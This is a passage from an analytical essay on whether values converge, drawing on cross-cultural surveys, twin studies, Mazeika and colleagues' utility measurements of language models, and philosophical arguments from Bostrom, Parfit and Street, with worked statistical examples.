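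Schwartz and Bardi tentatively explain the ranking by what societies need. Groups most need their members to cooperate, then to work and solve problems, and then to get some personal satisfaction. Parents and leaders therefore encourage kindness more than the pursuit of power. If this is right, a similar ranking should appear wherever people live in groups, but Schwartz and Bardi proposed the explanation after seeing the result, and the survey didn't test it.

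### From nations to twins

National averages make people look more alike than they are, because individual differences cancel out. Suppose any two people's ratings of the ten values correlate at *r*. The averages of two separate groups of *n* people then correlate at

$$\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With 200 people in each group, a correlation of 0.05 between individuals produces a correlation of 0.91 between the group averages. So nations can correlate at 0.9 even when individuals are barely correlated.

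Individuals seem to agree more than that. Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016), in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, measured eight of the values in German families with twins. The mothers' average scores varied across the eight values about as much as individual mothers' scores varied on any one value. A rough calculation from these figures gives a correlation of about 0.5 between two mothers' ratings. That is substantial agreement, but two mothers in the same country could still disagree about a lot.

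Identical twins who grow up together are the closest thing to running the same person's learning process, $v=L(s,e,c)$, twice. They have the same genome *s* and much of the same experience *e*. Kandler and colleagues studied 399 pairs of twins aged 7 to 11, including 138 identical pairs. The correlation between identical twins' values averaged 0.36, ranging from 0.19 for security to 0.50 for benevolence. Children answer questionnaires inconsistently, which lowers these correlations, but much of the variation remains within pairs even after a correction for this.

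Fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people, so comparing the two kinds of twins gives an estimate of heritability. This is the share of the differences between people in a population that is due to genetic differences. The simplest estimate is

$$h^2=2(r_{\text{identical}}-r_{\text{fraternal}})$$

If identical twins correlate at 0.4 and fraternal twins at 0.3, heritability is 0.2. Kandler and colleagues used a fuller model that included the twins' parents. On average, genes accounted for 26% of the differences between children, or 37% after correcting for measurement error. Experiences the twins didn't share accounted for 65%, or 50% after the correction. Parents passed on their values almost entirely through their genes.

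Heritability estimates for particular values vary a lot between studies. Achievement was the most heritable value in the German study, at 47%, but *Phenotypic, genetic and environmental properties of the Portrait Values Questionnaire* reports that in 695 Australian twins it was the only one of ten values with no genetic component. *Beyond culture and the family* (2020), a review of all the published twin studies of values, found that statistically significant estimates ran from 24.5% to 85.7%. Twin studies assume that growing up together makes fraternal twins as alike as it makes identical ones. Estimates from measured DNA are usually lower than those from twins. For behavioural problems, *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* gives 6% from DNA and 58% from twins.

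None of these percentages shows how far genes explain the values that people share. Nearly everyone is born with ten fingers for genetic reasons, but the heritability of finger number is low because most differences among adults come from accidents. A liking for kindness could likewise be almost entirely genetic and have a heritability near zero. A twin study also can't detect the effect of upbringing if every parent teaches that kindness matters more than power, because the teaching creates no differences between families. Both the parents and the children in Kandler and colleagues' study did rate benevolence high and power lowest.

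### Seven moral rules

Questionnaires mostly reach people who can read and are used to rating abstract ideas. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) instead used anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies, including hunter-gatherers and herders. They theorise that morality is a collection of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation, and predict that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly, and respecting other people's property.

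They searched 3,460 paragraphs for moral judgements about these behaviours and found 962, of which 961 were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anyone. In seven other passages, the Chuuk approved of respecting property.

This is strong evidence against the idea that all moral codes are equally likely, but 961 out of 962 overstates the agreement. Coders were told to count the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, though such phrases already sound like praise. The theory also predicts that people will condemn a cooperative act that interferes with a larger form of cooperation, so few observations could count against it. In a comment printed with the article, the psychologist Paul Bloom wondered what would falsify it. He also pointed out that people everywhere have moral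 views about sex and the treatment of the dead, which seem to have little to do with cooperation.

Of the seven rules, respect for property appeared in 54 of the 60 societies, helping relatives in 47, and fair division in only nine. Some of these gaps are probably due to missing records, since societies with more paragraphs written about them tended to have more of the rules. The count for fair division is also low because the definition excluded general praise for sharing.

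Curry and colleagues used a sample designed to reduce Galton's problem, with societies from six regions of the world, and found the rules about equally often in each region. They acknowledge that the sample doesn't solve the problem completely. All 60 societies also descend from the same early humans, so we can't tell from their agreement whether a different intelligent species would have arrived at the same rules.

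### The same values and opposite choices

Two societies can approve of the same things and still make opposite choices. Suppose a man knows that his brother stole from the village store. Reporting him would be worth 6 points to the group and cost the family 4. If a society gives weight *w* to family and 1 − *w* to the group, the score for reporting him is

$$6(1-w)-4w=6-10w$$

Reporting the brother is better when *w* is below 0.6, so a society with a weight of 0.55 favours reporting him and one with a weight of 0.7 favours silence. Both societies approve of loyalty to family and to the group and put family first, so a list or ranking of their values would not reveal the disagreement.

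Curry and colleagues could record only whether a society approved of something, not how strongly, but their impression was that priorities varied a good deal. Family seemed to outweigh the group in some societies and not in others, and some treated revenge as an overwhelming duty while others cared more about keeping the peace. Schwartz and Bardi measured strength and found similar but smaller differences. Teachers' and students' average ratings correlated at 0.93, but the two groups differed significantly on eight of the ten values.

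Disagreements are larger on more specific questions, and some have grown. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries to the World Values Survey, which has run in seven waves since 1981. They scaled the answers to each of 40 questions from 0 to 1, calculated every country's average, and measured how spread out the averages were in each wave. The averages moved further apart on 27 of the questions.

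The biggest changes concerned tolerance and obedience. Between the first wave and the last, the spread grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61% on whether euthanasia is, and 42% on whether children should learn obedience. In the first surveys of Australia and Pakistan, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the most recent surveys, the figures were 18% and 49%.

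The divergence is small when averaged over all 40 questions. A typical country's distance from the worldwide median grew by about 0.003 per wave, or roughly 0.02 over the whole period. Among 33 countries with data from three decades, values diverged between the 1990s and the 2000s but not measurably after that. Neighbouring countries became more alike in their values, even though the world as a whole diverged.

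These changes happened within a single lifetime, much too fast for genetic change to explain them. They also count against the idea that contact or wealth alone pushes all societies towards the same values. Canada and Hong Kong had similar incomes per person in 2000, and those incomes had roughly doubled in both by 2020. Acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap grew by half. Jackson and Medvedev suggest that each region's history influences what people do with their wealth, but they can't show what caused the changes.

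The findings are compatible with the shared ranking, because a person can value kindness above power and still think divorce is wrong. The broad ranking seems quite predictable from knowing that somebody is human, while a judgement about divorce depends much more on when and where they live.

### Utilities fitted to language models

Researchers can ask a language model far more questions than any person would answer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid striking the Earth. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the outcomes.

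They then fitted a score to each outcome. In their statistical model, which goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, each outcome's score varies from one question to the next along a bell curve with its own average and variance. Let *d* be the average for outcome *x* minus the average for outcome *y*, and let *s*² be the sum of their two variances. The language model then chooses *x* over *y* with probability

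$$\Phi(d/s)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 1/2, the language model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. The fit was good only if the scores predicted choices that the researchers had left out of the fitting.

The scores predicted these choices better for larger models. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%. So the largest models' answers fit a value function in the descriptive sense, at least for questions of this kind.

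Mazeika and colleagues then compared the lists of scores from different models. The lists were more alike among models that did better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and this held across model families. They call this pattern utility convergence and suspect the main cause is training on overlapping text.

Part of the trend could come from weaker models being less consistent. If two models' underlying values correlate at $r_{\text{true}}$, and the measurements have reliabilities $R_1$ and $R_2$, the measured correlation is about

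$$r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1R_2}$$

If two models had identical values, their measured correlation would be only 0.5 if each model's values were measured with a reliability of 0.5, and 0.95 if both reliabilities were 0.95. Since larger models answered more consistently, their measured similarity should be higher even if their underlying values were no closer. Weak models may also misunderstand some of the outcomes.

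The measured similarity between models also depends on the choice of outcomes. Almost any assistant would rank a fall in poverty above an asteroid strike, and every such pair raises the similarity. Random scores are therefore a weak baseline. A better test would use only outcomes that reasonable people rank differently, or compare the agreement between models with the agreement between people who answered the same questions.

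### Letters, wording and characters

One objection to this method is that a model's stated preferences may depend on how the question is asked. For some close choices, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model answers this way when it is indifferent but has to choose. For example, GPT-4o always answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000.

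The example is persuasive for that choice. But if a model always picks the same letter, averaging over both orders gives a 50–50 split, even if the model regards the two outcomes as incomparable. Someone who can't compare a walk on the beach with breakfast isn't necessarily indifferent between them, and a forced choice can't distinguish incomparability from indifference.

Mazeika and colleagues also varied the language, punctuation, phrasing and answer labels, and in some tests put the question after a long programming task. The scores stayed highly correlated across these changes, which is good evidence that the scores aren't just a product of one wording. The researchers ran these checks only on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and every version still made the model choose between two described outcomes.

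High correlations can also hide large changes in trade-offs. To find how a model trades one group's lives against another's, the researchers fitted a curve to its scores for *N* lives from group *X*:

$$U_X(N)=a_X\ln N+b_X$$

*Utility Engineering* reports that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The paper fits a curve, $a\ln N + b$, to the value a model places on saving $N$ lives in each country. If $a$ is the same for two countries, a ratio of ten means that their curves are $a\ln 10$ apart, which is also the gain from saving ten times as many people. When $a$ is small, the curves are nearly flat, and a slight shift in the scores can change the ratio severalfold. The ratio is therefore much less certain than the fact that a model prefers less poverty to more.

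Answers to such questions may also fail to predict what a model does. When Mazeika and colleagues let models answer freely, for example about which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option only a little over 60% of the time, though that is well above chance if there are many paintings. The models that chose crews for trading ships showed a similar gap between what they said and did.

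A model can also state very different preferences when it plays a different character. Mazeika and colleagues told one model, Llama 3.3 70B, to answer as various American politicians. Its scores as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its scores as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with its scores as Donald Trump. The similarity found between models is therefore between the assistant characters they play by default. Developers choose much of these characters and can change them. When the researchers fine-tuned a small model on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, its political bias fell, including on questions outside the training data.

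The newest of these models date from late 2024, so the trend may not continue in the much more capable models people use now.

### How many separate learners there are

If *n* learners are all correlated with each other at ρ because of a shared history, they are about as informative as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, 60 societies count as about nine. With ρ = 0.5, 23 language models count as about two, and adding more models of the same kind would never bring the total above two. These values of ρ are only illustrations. We can't read the real ones off the data, because two learners that agree through shared history look just like two that agree because the process favours a value.

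People have a common history because they share ancestors. They also share similar bodies, a long childhood and a need for other people's help, which are lasting conditions that might produce similar values again in any species that had them. The human evidence is therefore more informative than a simple count of independent societies suggests, but only about learners that live under similar conditions.

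The models' origins are less varied. Several were different-sized models from one family, such as Llama or Qwen, and nearly all were trained on overlapping text and then trained to be helpful assistants. Because people wrote that text, a model that rates kindness above power isn't independent support for the human ranking. It could have learned the ranking from what people wrote.

In both cases we also see only the values that survived. Societies whose values made cooperation impossible may have collapsed before anyone could describe them, and developers don't release models whose stated values they find appalling. This selection partly explains why some values are more common than others, but we can infer little from it about how often the learning process itself produces the values that were filtered out.

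Researchers can separate some of the causes of agreement by experimenting on models. They could train networks on two collections of text with very different values and give each network one of two kinds of post-training, repeating every combination with many random seeds. If networks trained on the same text agreed regardless of their post-training, the text would be the main source of agreement. If networks given the same post-training agreed regardless of their text, the main source would be developers' choices. Agreement across all four combinations would be better evidence that the learning process favours certain values, although the networks would still share an architecture and a training method.

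## Whether reflection makes values converge

People sometimes change their values by thinking about them. Someone who enjoys meat may read an argument about factory farms, find no answer to it, and come to care about chickens. If reflection regularly moves people with different values towards the same ones, it is a further stage of the learning process. Learners' values before reflection would then predict their final values poorly.

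The same could be true of AI systems. The behavioural selection model predicts an AI's motivations from the behaviour that training strengthens. Mallen has acknowledged that the model leaves out reflection, and that reflection might be the main cause of those motivations.

### Possible minds and probable ones

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) presents in *The Superintelligent Will*, may seem to rule out convergence. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

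The thesis is about which combinations are logically possible, so it gives no probabilities. It is consistent with a training process that produces paperclip-maximisers in half of its runs and with one that produces them in one run in a trillion, so it doesn't support a uniform prior over goals. It doesn't count against convergence either, because a cruel superintelligence could be possible even if every superintelligence anyone builds is kind. Gyges complains that some people who warn about AI treat the thesis as a claim about what is likely, then retreat to the claim about what is possible when challenged.

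### From moral truths to shared wants

Some people expect capable reasoners to converge because there is something for them to discover. Their argument has three premises:

1. Some moral truths hold whatever anyone thinks or wants.
2. Capable reasoners who reflect for long enough find these truths.
3. Finding them changes what a reasoner wants.

If all three premises are true, capable reasoners who start with different values will come to want the same things. Someone who assigns each premise a probability of 80%, assuming the earlier ones are true, should assign about 51% to all three being true, though values could also converge for some other reason.

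David Hume thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire, so he would have denied that finding moral truths is enough to make someone want something new. A man can believe that a train leaves at noon without wanting to catch it, and perhaps he can believe that he ought to give to charity without wanting to give. If so, two reasoners could agree on every moral truth and still want opposite things.

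Philosophers called internalists disagree, because they think anyone who sincerely believes stealing is wrong must be at least somewhat averse to stealing. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that even if internalists are right, people might avoid learning moral truths that would make them act against their own interests. Bostrom also argues that a strong enough desire could override any motivation from moral belief, so an agent could feel some reluctance and still keep making paperclips.

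The philosopher Michael Smith argued that we can have some confidence that fully rational people's desires would converge. In *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, Sobel (1999) argues that Smith doesn't justify this confidence. If "fully rational" only means well informed and consistent, it's unclear why people's desires would stop differing. If being fully rational includes having the right desires, then fully rational people's desires converge by definition, and we learn nothing about what real reasoners would do.

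Intelligent agents may also fail to find moral truths in the first place. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future experiences except those on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit considers this irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at planning. Similarly, an agent could excel at prediction and planning but lack whatever ability people need to recognise moral truths. The convergence argument therefore has to assume agents with more than the skill at prediction and planning that Bostrom calls intelligence.

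### Parfit's hope for agreement

Parfit made the fullest case for optimism. *Reasons and Persons* (1984) ends with the thought that non-religious ethics is still very young, so it isn't irrational to have high hopes that people will one day agree. In *On What Matters* (2011), he turned this hope into a Convergence Claim. *(outline for presentation, Nov. 5)* (2013), a reader's notes on the relevant chapter, lists the conditions under which Parfit expected nearly everyone to have similar enough beliefs about what matters:

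- They know all the relevant facts that aren't themselves about values.
- They use the same concepts of right, wrong and reasons.
- They understand the relevant arguments and have thought about them carefully.
- No distorting influence affects them.

This is an empirical prediction, though nobody has met the conditions. Parfit supports it by arguing that existing disagreements are less deep than they look. He attributes some to false beliefs about the facts, and others to self-interest or reluctance to admit a mistake. Some concern borderline cases. People who disagree about the status of human embryos, for example, still share the belief that killing innocent people is wrong. Parfit's main example of agreement is that suffering is bad for the person who suffers.

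The prediction of convergence is interesting only if we can identify distorting influences without checking whether people agree. If we treated every lasting disagreement as evidence of distortion, convergence would be guaranteed. In the notes, the reader questions whether commitment to one's own beliefs should count as a distortion, and suggests that people may agree that suffering is bad only because the word already means a bad experience. The prediction is also about beliefs, so it implies shared desires only if Hume was wrong that beliefs alone cannot produce desires.

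Parfit also argued that three rival moral theories, each in its best form, agree about which acts are wrong. Kantians ask which principles everyone could rationally will, contractualists ask which principles nobody could reasonably reject, and rule consequentialists ask which principles would make things go best if people followed them. Parfit compares them to climbers on different sides of one mountain. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *On What Matters, Volumes 1 and 2* objects that the argument relies on assumptions about reasons that Kantians may reject. The argument shows at most that a Kantian theory improved by Parfit's own standards agrees with rule consequentialism. That gives us little reason to expect actual Kantians to reach the same conclusions by reflecting on their own terms.

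There is also some evidence that some moral disagreements might survive ideal conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) describes research by the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett into why some kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North. They attribute the difference to a "culture of honour" that permits harsh responses to small insults. Many early settlers in the South came from herding societies, where a reputation for violent revenge discouraged cattle thieves. The philosopher John Doris and colleagues argue that ignorance of the facts doesn't explain this disagreement, so it might persist under ideal conditions. But few of the people involved have examined their views about honour systematically, and Doris and colleagues accept that their conclusion is tentative. Moral philosophers have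 done much more such reflection and still disagree, though a defender of Parfit could reply that they haven't had long to reach agreement.

Parfit thought that growing agreement over the centuries also supports convergence. But agreement can grow for reasons that have little to do with reflection. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy until the US government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 its president announced a divine revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

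Existing agreement may also be shallower than it looks. People who think only pleasure matters and people who think only satisfied preferences matter both value health, because it usually helps with pleasure and preferences alike. Forethought expects the two groups to disagree much more once technology lets each pursue exactly what it wants. The first group might favour a state of uniform bliss with hardly any preferences left, which the second could find worthless.

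### Street's dilemma

Even if careful reflection brought nearly everyone to agree, moral truth might not be the cause. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) argues that natural selection has strongly influenced the values that reflection starts from. People in very different cultures think that they have reason to survive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Creatures with the opposite values would have left few descendants.

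Street thinks that selection shaped these judgements indirectly. It acted on simpler tendencies that we share with other animals, such as an urge to feed one's young, and our considered judgements grew out of them. If people had evolved to be more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that aren't their own, our considered views about infanticide would probably be different.

This creates a dilemma for realists, who believe in evaluative truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. They have to decide whether those truths are related at all to the values that selection favoured.

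If natural selection shaped our values without any relation to independent truths about what is valuable, Street argues, most of our values are probably wrong. She compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would arrive only by luck. A realist can answer that reflection lets us correct our course. Street replies that we can assess some of our values only by relying on others, which selection also influenced, so reflection would be subject to the same distortion.

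Street also rejects the other possibility, that there is a relation because ancestors who recognised evaluative truths were better at surviving. She thinks there is a better scientific explanation. Valuing their children led our ancestors to look after them, whether or not children are valuable, just as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. This explanation is simpler because it doesn't need independent evaluative truths. It also explains why people tend to treat outsiders worse. Many people now reject that tendency, and a talent for recognising moral truth would not explain it. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga, 2015) defends the idea that selection tracked moral truth by arguing that the three main objections to it are flawed.

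*Knowing What Matters*, the subject of *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters* (2018), argues instead that a realist can give a substantive explanation of why our values are reliable, one that uses moral premises. For example, pain is bad and selection made us averse to it, so selection led us to the truth on this point. Street's answer to the compass applies here too, since our confidence that pain is bad comes from the same set of values whose reliability is in question.

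Street also denies that pain is bad independently of our attitudes. If a patient with a broken leg took a drug and started to enjoy the sensation, Street doesn't think the patient would be making a mistake. If a sensation counts as pain only when the person dislikes it, then its badness depends on an attitude. A realist could accept this and still hold that pain is bad whatever anyone *believes* about it.

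The claim that we could only have found moral truths by luck is partly a counting argument. Street thinks it extremely unlikely that we were so lucky, because there are so many logically possible evaluative judgements and truths. But this only follows if we spread our probability widely over the possible truths. A realist may think "pain is bad" was always far more likely to be true than "we have reason to scream at purple things", and so not find it a great coincidence that selection favoured it. The realist's opinion also comes from values that selection shaped, so I don't think either side has a neutral prior.

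*Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes another common reply, that the dilemma proves too much. If it refutes realism about reasons for action, it should also refute realism about reasons for belief, which many philosophers find much harder to give up. Street accepts that the dilemma probably applies to reasons for belief too.

Predicting values doesn't require settling whether realism is true. Forethought suggests asking whether aliens and AI systems would converge with humans, or whether convergence requires similar starting points. If reflection leads to moral truths that motivate whoever finds them, intelligent creatures descended from social insects should eventually agree with us about the value of an individual life. If Street is right, they might reflect just as carefully and still think that a life matters only for its use to the colony. Agreement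 among humans fits both views, because humans share many starting points.

### What consistency can settle

Street doesn't conclude that nothing is valuable. One alternative to realism that Street gives as an example is the view that a person's values are correct if the person would still hold them in reflective equilibrium, the state in which their judgements fit together after they have revised each in light of the others. On this view, people can still be wrong about what matters. For example, a man who looks down on outsiders may find that his contempt conflicts with things he cares about more.

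Consistency rules out many patterns of preference. Ten options form 45 pairs, so there are $2^{45}$, or about 35 trillion, ways to prefer one option in each pair. Only 10!, or 3,628,800, of these put the options in a consistent order, which is about one in ten million. But consistency doesn't favour any of these orderings over the others, so even the man who ignores future Tuesdays could be perfectly consistent.

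Reflection can repair an inconsistency in more than one way. Suppose Nadia would rather visit her mother than work, would rather work than rest, and would rather rest than visit her mother. These preferences form a cycle, so she has to reverse at least one of them to be consistent. If she examines them one at a time and keeps each unless it conflicts with those she has already kept, she will keep the first two and reverse the third, so the order in which she examines them determines which one she reverses.

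| Preference Nadia examines last | Her final ranking |
|---|---|
| Rest over visit | Visit, work, rest |
| Visit over work | Work, rest, visit |
| Work over rest | Rest, visit, work |

All three rankings are consistent, and each keeps two of the three original preferences. Nadia's top priority depends entirely on which preference she examines last. Someone who began with the opposite cycle and used the same method would end up with one of the other three possible rankings, so the two could never reach the same ranking.

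This is a problem for the view that people should value whatever an idealised version of them would value. *On the limits of idealized values* lists indeterminacy among that view's difficulties, and Nadia has at least three idealised versions with different priorities. Forethought describes many other choices that reflection leaves open, such as how much weight to give intuitions compared with simple theories, which arguments to find persuasive, and whether to care about consistency at all. Even two people who decide that only pleasure matters would also have to agree about which experiences are best for their values to converge.

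Forethought therefore compares reflection to a partly random walk. People agree about many things today, but they may only be close together because they haven't walked far. If two people start at the same place and each take *n* steps of equal length in random directions, the typical distance between them is about

$$\sqrt{2n}$$

steps. That is about 14 steps after 100 steps each, and 141 after 10,000.

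Even a weak pull towards a common point would keep two people's values from drifting ever further apart. If each person moves a tenth of the way towards that point before every random step, the typical distance between them levels off at about three step lengths, however many steps they take. Moral truths could provide such a pull if people can find them and care about them. Shared reactions such as a dislike of pain could provide one too, but only for reasoners who have those reactions.
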